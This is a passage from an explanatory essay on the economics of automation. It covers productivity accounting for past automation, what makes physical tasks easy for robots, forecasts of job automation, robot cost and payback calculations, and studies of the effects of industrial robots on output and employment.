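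Those numbers probably overstate the effect of containers alone. Governments built container ports where they expected trade to grow, and the comparison between products only partly corrects for that. David Hummels, who collected historical freight prices, found little sign that ocean shipping became cheaper in the 1970s, when fuel prices soared. Most of the benefit may have come from speed, reliability and less theft, which freight prices don't measure.

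A large rise in trade also means a much smaller rise in income. In many standard trade models, one formula gives the gain:

income after / income before = (home share before / home share after)^(1/ε)

The home share is the fraction of a country's spending that goes to its own goods, and ε, the trade elasticity, is about 5. Suppose imports triple from 5% to 15% of spending. The home share then falls from 95% to 85%, and income rises by 2.2%. These models leave out some benefits, such as the pressure foreign competition puts on domestic firms to improve, but even a gain a few times larger would put the container in the same range as the railway and the tractor. Each transformed an industry, and each probably raised national output by between 2% and 10%.

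### Where productivity growth came from

Adding up case studies one machine at a time would take forever. Jones and Tonetti instead divide all TFP growth into three parts:

TFP growth = (capital share × growth in machines' productivity) + (labour share × growth in workers' productivity) + other TFP growth

Machines' productivity here means how much a machine gets done at a task it already performs, and workers' productivity means the same for people. The last term covers everything else, such as better products or a better allocation of resources between firms.

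This sum has no term for the switch from a worker to a machine, because a firm about to switch pays the same either way. A cotton grower who bought a mechanical picker in the first year it cost no more than hand picking saved no money that year. The grower gained later, as the machines improved while hand picking stayed the same.

So in one sense automation contributed nothing to growth, as Jones and Tonetti readily say. They compare measuring its contribution to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google added very little in their first year, but if one credits all their later growth to their founding, new firms account for nearly all growth.

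The result also depends on machines improving gradually, which they don't always do. If McLean's costings were even roughly right, the first shippers to use containers saved a lot on the day they switched. The comparison leaves out the cost of new ships, boxes and quays, so the true immediate saving was less than 97%, though surely more than zero.

To find out how fast machines improved, Jones and Tonetti work backwards from the national accounts. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, with σ at 0.3, the reasoning goes like this:

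1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Some of that growth happened because machines took over tasks and left workers to concentrate on fewer of them. Each year about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did passed to machines. The model converts this into 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points of growth.
3. Subtracting leaves −0.1 points a year for better workers and other TFP growth combined.
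4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so about 1.3 points must have come from machines improving faster than people. Because capital received only 35% of income, the machines' advantage at a given task must have been larger than that. With unrounded figures it comes to at least 3.6 points a year.

The finding that people hardly improved in seventy years excludes the effect of more schooling, which the official statistics already set aside. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduate is at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate of 1950 was, and the answer is probably not much.

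The calculation gives a minimum only if the tasks that pass to machines use at least as much labour as the average task that people keep. Jones and Tonetti think this is likely because machines tend to be good at what people find slow and difficult. Threshing is a good example, but nobody has yet measured whether the condition holds across a whole economy.

One piece of supporting evidence doesn't depend on counting tasks. The accounts imply that capital as a whole became 1.0% less effective each year, which is very surprising because the period produced the microchip. The decline makes sense if firms kept spreading their capital over more tasks, leaving less for each one.

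### Freezing the list of automated tasks

Although the switch itself may add nothing, Jones and Tonetti consider what would have happened without it. They imagine that no further task passed from people to machines after 1950, while existing machines, people and everything else went on improving at their historical rates. Looms in a textile mill could have kept getting faster, but no machine could have replaced a typist or a switchboard operator.

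Faster looms would have made cloth cheaper, and because σ is below 1, spending on cloth would have fallen as a share of the total. The same would have happened to every other task that machines already did in 1950, so machines would have kept improving at a shrinking part of the economy. In the calculation, the capital share in private business falls almost to zero by 2023. The actual share that year was 42%.

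| US sector | Starting year | Actual TFP growth (% a year) | Growth lost (points a year) | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 20% |

Jones and Tonetti present the losses as minimums. Private-business TFP would have risen by about 12% between 1950 and 2023, whereas it actually rose about 2.4-fold.

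Agriculture has a lower share than private business, even though it is the industry people most associate with machines replacing labour. It lost nearly as many points, but farm productivity grew almost three times as fast, and much of that growth came from sources other than the machines' advantage over people, plausibly including better seed and livestock. The figures for motor vehicles and retail would probably be higher if the data went back to 1950, because the losses build up over time.

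Jones and Tonetti say this is an accounting exercise. If engineers had been unable to automate new tasks, they would have worked harder on something else, and growth would have fallen less than this exercise implies. The private business figure also covers all automation, including spreadsheets and payroll software, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of physical machines. The figures for motor vehicles and agriculture come closer, with losses of 57% and 28%.

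### How far to trust the 87%

A more serious problem is that Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool count the tasks, because they decided that hiring research assistants to go through the history of each industry would take too long. The model listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimated what fraction of each task machines did in various years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

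Repeating it would reveal random error, but not any mistake the model makes every time. A list of tasks also has no natural level of detail. A list with ten paperwork tasks and two assembly tasks will show a different rate of automation from one with two paperwork tasks and ten assembly tasks. The instructions also allowed only tasks that already existed in 1950, which suits the theory but leaves out everything people have started doing since.

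These results depend heavily on how quickly tasks pass to machines. If half as many did so each year, step 2 above would yield about 1.2 points instead of 2.4, and the machines' estimated advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding cell of their freezing results blank. Their formula implies that the guaranteed loss would be at most about 3% of TFP growth, since 35% of 0.1 is 0.035 points a year.

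The result also depends on the elasticity σ. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used a baseline of 0.5 and put the loss at 134%. The March version of the paper lowered the baseline to 0.3 and the loss to 87%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written in July, gives Jones's elasticity as 0.2, which would put the loss between 57% and 87%.

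| σ | Rate at which tasks pass to machines | Machines' advantage (points a year) | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | as counted | 2.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 | as counted | 3.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | as counted | 6.2 | 134% |
| 0.3 | half | 0.1 | about 3% at most (from their formula) |
| 0.5 | half | 1.2 | 45% (January slides) |

A loss above 100% is possible in principle and means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. But at σ = 0.5 the calculation also implies that better workers and all other sources of TFP growth together subtracted at least 0.9 points a year, enough to cut productivity nearly in half over the period, which is hard to believe. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or the model counted too much automation, and the last row shows that the second explanation gives a sensible answer. The 87% could easily be 45% or 60%. The contribution of new automation would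 be negligible only if the count had a large error and σ was also low.

### Why growth stayed near 2%

Jones points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. That is nearly a twentyfold increase, which no earlier society came close to. Machines, most of them narrow, produced much of that increase, but none made growth permanently faster.

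Farming's TFP grew by 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, or about tenfold in total. When farming was 6.8% of GDP, growth at that rate added about 0.22 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy. At 0.7% of GDP, it adds about 0.02. Farm machines had made food so cheap that further improvements in them added little to overall growth. Keeping overall growth steady required automating tasks in other sectors. Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. On that pessimistic reading, a good generation of robots would keep growth at 2% for another few decades.

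We can't tell from the historical record whether that reading is right, because the pace of automation hardly varied. By ChatGPT's count, machines have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950, and slightly fewer since 2000. Growth was also steady. No leading economy has automated at twice that pace for thirty years, so we haven't seen what would happen if one did.

Two partial precedents are more encouraging. Income per person in Britain grew by well under 0.5% a year for most of the eighteenth century and by about 1% a year from the 1830s, after spinning machines, power looms and steam engines had spread. Those machines were as narrow as any robot, so narrow machines have accelerated growth at least once, although from a very low base and alongside many other changes. Later, South Korea and Taiwan sustained growth of 6% or more for decades while they adopted a century's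 worth of machinery already invented elsewhere. They also built schools, saved heavily and copied management methods, so machines account for only part of the growth.

Growth in South Korea and Taiwan slowed as they caught up, because they had no backlog of proven machines left to buy. A leading economy has no such backlog, so it could grow as fast as they once did only if engineers learned to automate many more kinds of physical work in a short time.

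## Which physical tasks are easier to automate

How difficult people find a task is a poor guide to whether machines will take it over next. Welding takes a person months to learn, yet factory robots weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A teenager can wire up a computer after watching a video, but as of February 2026 no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of what robots can do.

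### What makes a task easy for a machine

Repetitive tasks are easier to automate because engineers must program, equip and test a machine before it does any useful work. If that costs $200,000, it adds 10 cents to each weld when the machine makes two million, but $100 when it makes two thousand.

Tasks are also easier to automate when the shape and position of the parts are known. Many factory arms have no camera and replay a stored movement, which works as long as every part arrives in the same place and the same way up. If parts can lie anywhere, the machine needs a camera, software that recognises the part, and a way to choose where to grip it, any of which can fail.

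Handling soft materials is harder to automate than handling rigid ones. Six numbers fully specify a box's position and orientation, but no short list of numbers can describe a crumpled shirt, which also changes shape as soon as the gripper touches it.

Some tasks also tolerate more error than others. A parcel can land anywhere in a bin, but a plug that is a millimetre off won't go in. Rivière and Denain cite a robot that inserted four types of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. Cramped spaces make precision harder, because the arm blocks the camera's view and may hit something on the way in. Wiring a computer combines all these problems, since the robot has to push flexible cables into small sockets inside a crowded case.

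A robot arm that shares an aisle with workers has to slow down or stop when somebody comes close, while one behind a fence can run at full speed.

When one feature of a task makes it hard to automate, engineers can often compensate by improving the others. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and it reports 99% reliability at human speed. Cables that twist and sag are difficult for robots to handle, but the packs on a production line are alike and their sockets are easy to reach.

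Rivière and Denain's broadest finding is that robots that move around are already in commercial use, while robots for most tasks that involve handling objects are still in the laboratory. A delivery robot has to avoid touching things, whereas one that packs, plugs things in or folds has to touch them in exactly the right way.

### What failures cost

If a robot makes 600 picks an hour and an attendant needs two minutes to sort out each failure, the number of robots one attendant can look after depends on the failure rate.

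| Failure rate | Failures per hour | Attendant's time per robot, each hour | Robots per attendant | Attendant's pay per 100 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 60 minutes | 1 | $4.17 |
| 1% | 6 | 12 minutes | 5 | $0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 50 | $0.08 |

At a 5% failure rate the robot saves no labour, because a person picking at the same speed would also cost $4.17 per 100 picks. Cutting failures to 1% saves $3.34 per 100 picks. Cutting them further to 0.1% lets each attendant cover ten times as many robots as at 1%, but saves only another 75 cents. In practice each attendant would cover somewhat fewer robots, because several sometimes fail close together and some have to wait.

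Faster recovery can save as much operator time as better reliability. If a remote operator could resolve each failure in 12 seconds, a robot that fails 1% of the time would need no more attention than one that fails 0.1% of the time and takes two minutes to fix.

The calculation changes when failures do damage. If each failure ruins a $20 item, a 1% failure rate costs $20 per 100 picks, nearly five times what the human picker earns for the same work. So a robot can be good enough for cardboard boxes but too expensive to use on glassware, even if it drops both equally often.

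Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists who put reliability in commercial warehouse handling above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. On the figures above, one attendant could look after five robots at 99% reliability and fifty at 99.9%.

Speed also matters, but less. Rivière and Denain say that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and that working 20 hours a day compensates for this. But 20 hours is only two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so most of these robots would still get less done in a day than one worker, and would have to be cheap to run.

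### Routine tasks and Moravec's paradox

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a worker can do by following explicit rules. According to a review by the research group Epoch AI, their model's predictions matched the evidence on demand for labour. Josten and Lordan (2022), in *Automation and the changing nature of work*, add that a later measure of routine work closely followed the loss of mid-skill jobs over several decades.

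The theory was less successful at predicting which physical tasks would be easier to automate. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave picking and sorting as examples of routine manual work, which they expected machines to take over, and truck driving as an example of non-routine work, where they saw little scope for automation. Driving has since become one of the most automatable physical jobs, and driverless haul trucks already work in mines. Picking mixed goods took much longer to automate than the theory implied. The work feels repetitive to people because they adjust to each new object without noticing, but a bag of crisps and a hardback book pose different problems for a machine.

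In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for only a very short time. People therefore underestimate how much computation it takes to pick up a cup.

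Moravec's paradox correctly predicted that office work would be easier for AI than plumbing, but it is less helpful for comparing physical tasks. It implies that moving around should be harder to automate than using tools, because animals moved around long before they used tools. Yet robots mastered moving around first, partly because wheels and flat floors meant they didn't have to walk.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses the paradox to score more than 900 occupations. Online merchants and logistics analysts are among the most exposed, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters are among the least. Maintenance, agriculture and construction are the least exposed categories. The ranking is plausible as a measure of what is difficult for today's AI, but it doesn't show what machines can replace in agriculture, where they took over most of the work long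 ago. A combine harvester doesn't need a farmhand's eyes or fingers because its designers found a different way to harvest grain.

The paradox may also be weakening. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a set of challenges for humanoids, from opening a door to buttoning a shirt. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. That was much faster than Holson expected, but a robot that succeeds once on video may still fail too often to be useful. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the challenges the company attempted.

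### What 150 years of patents say about manual work

*Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2019) measured how closely new inventions matched the work people did from 1850 to 2002.

1. They scored each patent on how much its text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones, and kept the top 10% as breakthroughs.
2. They converted the patents and the official descriptions of each occupation's tasks into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers.
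3. They kept the closest fifth of all pairs of patents and occupations, and added up each occupation's scores for the breakthroughs of each period.

Both routine and non-routine manual tasks were highly exposed throughout. After 1980, inventions became more closely related to cognitive tasks. Work that depends on dealing with people had low exposure in every period.

When an occupation's exposure score was one standard deviation higher, its share of employment also grew 0.55 to 0.64 percentage points a year more slowly over the next decade. Over twenty years, the gap widened to about 15–17%.

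In window glass making, machines replaced a non-routine skill. Glass blowing took years of practice, and no one could have written it down as a set of rules. The cylinder machine, patented in the early 1900s, made window glass mechanically. By 1905 many hand plants had closed and blowers' wages had fallen by 40%. The inventors changed the process, so they did not have to understand what a blower's hands and lungs were doing.

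Similar wording alone doesn't show whether an invention replaces workers or helps them. Kogan and colleagues infer that it mostly replaced them because employment and wages later fell. They also used job descriptions from 1991, which poorly describe what a weaver did in 1880. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write descriptions for each decade from 1850 to 2010. Exposure of manual tasks was still associated with falling employment, while exposure of interpersonal tasks had no consistent effect. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment until the 1960s and falling employment afterwards.

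Liu and colleagues also found that, for the same average exposure, an occupation did better if the new technology affected only a few of its tasks. The automatic telephone exchange did nearly everything a switchboard operator did, and the job disappeared. When a machine takes over only part of a job, workers can spend more time on the rest.

### Frey and Osborne's forecast

The best-known forecast of automation is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's from 2013. They asked AI researchers whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, then used a statistical model to extend the answers to all US jobs. The model used nine ratings from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each job involves. Three ratings covered physical demands that are hard to automate (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped or awkward positions), and the other six covered creative and social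 skills. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

The bottlenecks were well chosen, since robots still struggle with dexterity and cramped spaces. But the scores for individual jobs were often strange. Hand sewers and watch repairers received 99%, although both jobs depend on nimble fingers.

Later researchers also objected to treating a job as a single thing, because most jobs mix tasks that a machine can do with tasks it can't. Josten and Lordan report that one estimate based on the tasks within jobs put only 9% of jobs in rich countries at risk, and another put 14% at high risk. The gap between 9% and 47% comes mostly from differences in method. Epoch AI found little agreement between published measures of which jobs are automatable.

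A Bureau of Labor Statistics article took the occupations that writers on automation most often cited as doomed and compared their employment in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with official projections to 2029. It found little evidence that job losses were accelerating in general. Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck driving a 79% chance of automation, but the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.6 million in 2012 to about 2 million in 2023.

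The article suggests several reasons such forecasts overshoot. Cheaper warehousing can lead people to order more online, so the number of warehouse workers grows even as each building needs fewer. Employers give workers new tasks when machines take over old ones. Job titles also cover a wider range of work than they seem to. Some estimates counted three million American drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those delivered cement locally.

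Frey and Osborne asked what machines would be able to do, not what employers would install. Judged on that narrower question, their forecast for physical work has been more accurate than it looks from the employment figures.

### What predicted automation from 1999 to 2019

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked at which jobs had actually become automated, rather than at forecasts. They collected 1,505 expert reports on the degree of automation in 832 US job types between 1999 and 2019. The ratings come from O*NET and run from 0 to 100, where about 50 means moderately automated and about 75 highly automated (Business Insider, *The 12 most automated jobs in the US*).

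Scholl and Hanson first tried to predict the ratings from pay, the number of people in each job, and two published scores of how vulnerable jobs were to future automation. Better-paid and more common jobs were more automated, as one would expect if employers automate where they can save most. The vulnerability scores also helped predict the ratings, but all these factors together explained only about 15% of the variation between jobs.

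Scholl and Hanson then tested 251 ordinary job features from O*NET. The best 25 explained about 55% of the variation in automation, and once these were included, pay, employment and the vulnerability scores added little. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. Repeating the same tasks and working indoors in a controlled environment also predicted more automation. Variety, creative thinking and working physically close to other people predicted less automation.

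The 55% probably overstates somewhat how well the features predict automation, because Scholl and Hanson chose the best 25 from a long list. The top predictor is also partly circular. A worker who keeps pace with a bottling line already works beside a machine, so the pace may be a result of automation as much as a cause. The ratings also cover software as well as machinery.

However, the same features predicted automation just as well at the end of the period as at the start. If deep learning had opened up new kinds of work by 2019, the pattern should have shifted. In May 2025, Robin Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying that five more years of data had not changed the results much. The added data still leave out most of the recent progress in robotics.

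The jobs' features did become more suitable for automation, enough to raise their predicted level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation. That would move a job from the middle of the ranking to above roughly 63% of jobs. Yet the experts reported no significant rise in average automation. In Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson quotes the paper's warning that the experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 would look old-fashioned twenty years later, so automation may have risen a lot without raising the ratings.

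In *Automation As Colonization Wave* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains the change in jobs by comparing automation to the settlement of new land. Settlers tended to clear land next to existing settlements, where they could buy supplies and sell crops. Similarly, automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Once a machine packs the boxes, for example, they reach the next worker in a standard size, at a steady rate and with a readable label, all of which a stacking robot needs.

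If Hanson is right, automation can spread for decades without any new invention, because narrow machines would gradually create the structured environments that other narrow machines need. But the analogy suggests that work far from any machine, such as mending a roof, will not be automated for a long time unless robots become able to handle disordered environments.

Scholl and Hanson found that jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. This seems to conflict with the patent research, which found clear losses. The most likely explanation is that changes in expert ratings over twenty years are a noisy measure, while the patent studies cover a century and identify major inventions.

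### Possible and profitable

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person. In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT compared these costs for visual tasks, such as checking products for defects. In their example, a small bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. They estimated that the visual tasks that would be cheaper to automate account for only about 23% of the wages paid for such work across the US economy.

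Vision software has become much cheaper since those estimates. But the bakery's main problem remains, which is that it does too little of the task to spread a fixed cost over. A large food company with a thousand bakers could save $2.9 million a year with much the same software.

The most detailed recent study of what robots can do is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). It rates how well today's robots could perform the tasks in about 900 US occupations. Physical tasks take up 46% of all working hours, and robots can do tasks that take up 34%, or about three quarters of the physical work. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

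The three-quarters figure depends heavily on the surroundings. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots can do 49.8% of physical tasks only in places built for them, such as an assembly line, and can't do another 26.3% at all. They can do the remaining 24% or so in more ordinary places, from a tidy warehouse to a public road. Driving jobs dominate the list of the most exposed occupations, with taxi drivers at the top.

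Hand packers are one of the few groups of workers who already cost more than the robots that could replace them. The robot costs about $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for the worker. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, the robot costs between 3.8 and nearly 6 times as much as the worker. Factories have used welding robots for decades, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the finished work. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, attributes the high cost of replacing welders to these other tasks.

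Welding also shows a bias in the 0.3% figure. Employers have already installed robots for most tasks where they are clearly cheaper, so those tasks no longer appear in descriptions of people's work. A similar survey in 1960 would probably also have found few remaining tasks that machines could already do more cheaply, yet much automation followed. The figure is a better measure of how much employers could save by automating now than of how much work robots could eventually do.

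Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for the cost-competitive share of working hours to reach 10%. Over 40 years, that rate cuts the price by about 70%. The forecast depends on the assumed rate, since prices falling by 10% a year would reach the same cut in about 12 years. According to 최, a further 20% off the price of robots would raise the share only to 0.8%.

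One limit on the economic impact of robots is that they are best at low-wage work, so each hour of labor they replace saves relatively little. El Español reports that workers in jobs highly exposed to automation earn $22.88 an hour on average, while those in unexposed jobs earn $52.97.

Robots extend automation to work that software can't do. Language models alone could affect about half of all tasks, and adding robots raises the total to about 81%. In transport and logistics, the share rises from under 15% to around 90%. These figures include everything robots could do in specially built surroundings, so most of the added tasks would first need expensive changes to the workplace.

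Anthropic also found that each year in the past, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. Jones and Tonetti found that tasks passed to machines at a similar rate, although their count covers all kinds of work. At 2% a year, half of the physical work that robots can't do today would still be beyond them in 34 years. Anyone who expects much faster progress has to argue that recent robots break with the trend.

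In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) ask what robots could affect if that break came. They had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, relate to the 52 human abilities that O*NET lists. They then scored 774 occupations by the abilities each one needs. Pile-driver operators scored highest, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers.

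A high score means that the job uses abilities that robot builders are working on, whether or not any robot can do the job. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound and leave out cost, reliability and regulation. This is how construction can rank near the top of their index and near the bottom of the one based on Moravec's paradox. They also cite earlier research that found installing and integrating robots to be a major barrier compared with the price of the hardware, so cheaper robot arms alone may not change much.

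### A ranking of physical tasks

The table ranks eight kinds of work from easiest to hardest to automate. The ranking is a judgment based on the features above and on what robots do today. The middle ranks are close, and a well-designed workplace could easily change their order.

| Rank | Kind of work | Why it ranks there | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transport in a structured space | The machine carries a standard load over a mapped floor and touches little else | In commercial use in warehouses, according to Rivière and Denain |
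| 2 | Palletising (stacking boxes on pallets) | Boxes are rigid, often identical, and arrive at a known spot | Factories have used robot arms for this for decades; mixed sizes are harder |
| 3 | Parcel sorting | A barcode identifies each parcel and small errors in placing it do no harm, but parcels arrive jumbled and some are soft | Conveyor systems have long routed parcels; in a one-hour test, a humanoid handled loose ones with 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker |
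| 4 | Picking mixed items | Every object is different, but one good grip is usually enough | In commercial use, with reliability above 99% |
| 5 | Stowing | The robot has to find or make room among items already on the shelf | Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item |
| 6 | Truck loading | Boxes of different sizes must form a tight, stable stack, and one bad placement affects the rest | Robots unload boxes commercially, apparently faster than people; loading is less proven |
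| 7 | Sewing | Cloth stretches and folds while the machine has to keep two layers aligned | People still sew most clothes, despite the high score from Sartor and colleagues |
| 8 | Repair on site | Every fault is different, access is often poor, and the worker has to find the problem before fixing it | Robots can do little of this work even in highly controlled surroundings, according to Anthropic |

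## Industrial robots in factories

General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961 in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, estimates that the world's factories had 5 million robots by 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation assumes that every robot works for twelve years after its sale.

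Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, followed by the United States with almost 38,500, Japan with about 36,200 and South Korea with 30,000. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Together, these three industries accounted for 72% of China's new robots.

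The federation expects 655,000 robots to be installed in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Growth at that rate, about 7% a year, would double annual installations in a decade. Manufacturing employs roughly 500 million people worldwide, and there is still only about one robot for every hundred of them.

### Inside a robot cell

A robotic cell might weld a bracket to the steel frame of a car seat. An operator lays both pieces in a fixture, whose pins and clamps hold them in the same position every time. Sensors on the clamps detect whether the parts are there. The operator steps back through a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machinery if anyone interrupts it, and presses a button. A turntable then swings the loaded fixture round to the robot and brings the previous frame back for unloading.

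The welding arm follows a stored path. A programmer created the path by steering the arm with a handheld control, saving the position at each point, and setting the speed and welding current between points. If a bracket were bent by three millimetres, the arm would weld it in the wrong place, so more expensive cells locate the metal by touching it with the welding wire before they start, or track the seam as they weld.

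A fence surrounds the robot's work area because a fast steel arm can kill someone. Opening the fence's gate cuts power to the motors. Some lighter arms limit their own speed and force so they can work without a fence.

Integration is the work of making the arm, turntable, clamps, welder and safety equipment work as one machine. Engineers have to design the fixture, check that the torch can reach every seam, write the control program, and decide what happens when a clamp fails to close. When the factory switches to another seat, workers bolt in a different fixture, load its program, weld a few test pieces and cut them open to inspect the joints.

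Integrating a robot arm into a factory often costs more than the arm itself. The federation valued the 381,000 robots sold in 2017 at $16.2 billion, or about $42,500 each. It valued complete systems, including software, peripheral equipment and engineering, at $48 billion, or about $126,000 per robot. A robot maker spreads its design costs over thousands of identical arms, but an integrator may design a fixture that only one factory will use.

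### When a robot pays for itself

The median American welder earned $51,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Benefits make up about 30% of what private employers spend on a worker, so a welder costs about $73,000 a year. Suppose the $126,000 cell welds as much as two people when it runs without interruption but needs one person to load it, so it saves one welder per shift. If power, repairs and program corrections cost $10,000 a year per shift, a cell that runs one shift a day saves a net $63,000 a year and pays for itself in two years.

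The answer depends on the number of shifts and how often the cell switches products. Suppose each changeover takes two hours, during which the cell produces nothing.

| Time from one changeover to the next | One shift a day | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changeovers | 2.0 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 40 working hours | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 8 working hours | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
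| 4 working hours | never | never | never |

In the last row, the cell stands still half the time and welds only as much as one person. Since it needs one person to load it, it saves no labour. The table leaves out the cost of a new fixture for each product, which would make short runs look even worse.

Halving the price of the arm cuts the cost of the system by only 17% and shortens the payback at one shift without changeovers from 2.0 years to 1.7. Faster changeovers can help more. If software cut each changeover from two hours to thirty minutes, a cell that switches products every eight hours would pay for itself in 2.3 years instead of 4.8. The federation says that programming and integration are already getting easier, and AI can probably do the most for ordinary factory robots in the near future by making them easier still.

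The arithmetic also helps explain why few firms own robots. In the US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, about 2% of all firms and 9% of manufacturers used robots, but those manufacturers employed about 45% of factory workers, because large firms have the long production runs that robots need.

### Effects on output and jobs

Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, compared 14 industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether output per hour grew faster in industries that added more robots per hour worked. Because thriving industries might buy more robots, they also predicted each industry's robot use from how much of its work in 1980, before robots were common, consisted of tasks that robots could later do.

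Graetz and Michaels concluded that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about one sixth of the total. Over fourteen years, that raises output per hour by about 5%. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added a similar 0.35 points a year to British productivity growth, but over sixty years, from 1850 to 1910. Graetz and Michaels also found that the gain from adding robots shrank as industries used more of them, as one would expect if firms automate the easiest tasks first.

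They found no clear effect on total employment, though robots appeared to reduce the employment of low-skilled workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found larger losses by comparing places. They calculated how exposed each American local labour market was to robots:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's workers × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

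An area with many car plants therefore has much higher measured exposure to robots than one with many hotels. The measure also subtracts the robots an industry would have added simply by growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted exposure from the robots that the same industries added in Europe, to avoid mistaking an American slump for an effect of robots. The areas that later had the highest exposure did not have different trends from other areas before 1990.

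The study covered 19 industries and 722 areas. Between 1990 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. According to MIT Sloan, in an area with that much exposure, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77%, compared with an area with none. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs lost per robot.

The national loss is smaller than the local loss because people everywhere gain from cheaper cars and appliances. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* estimates it at 3.3 jobs per robot, with wages about 0.4% lower. The job estimate depends on a model of trade between areas, because comparing areas can't reveal a benefit that reaches all of them. It implies that robots had eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs by 2007. American manufacturing lost nearly 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, so robots can explain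 only a small part of that decline.

Firms that buy robots usually grow. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20–25% more than similar firms without them and employed about 10% more people. Labour's share of their costs fell by 5–7 percentage points. More productive firms were more likely to adopt robots in the first place, so the comparison may still overstate the gain.

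However, growing firms take customers from their competitors, and the Spanish firms without robots lost output and jobs. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found the same pattern in France, where only 598 of about 55,000 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Adopters hired workers, but total employment fell in industries where adoption spread. So a factory manager can be right that robots created jobs at the plant even if they reduced employment in the industry.

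### So-so automation

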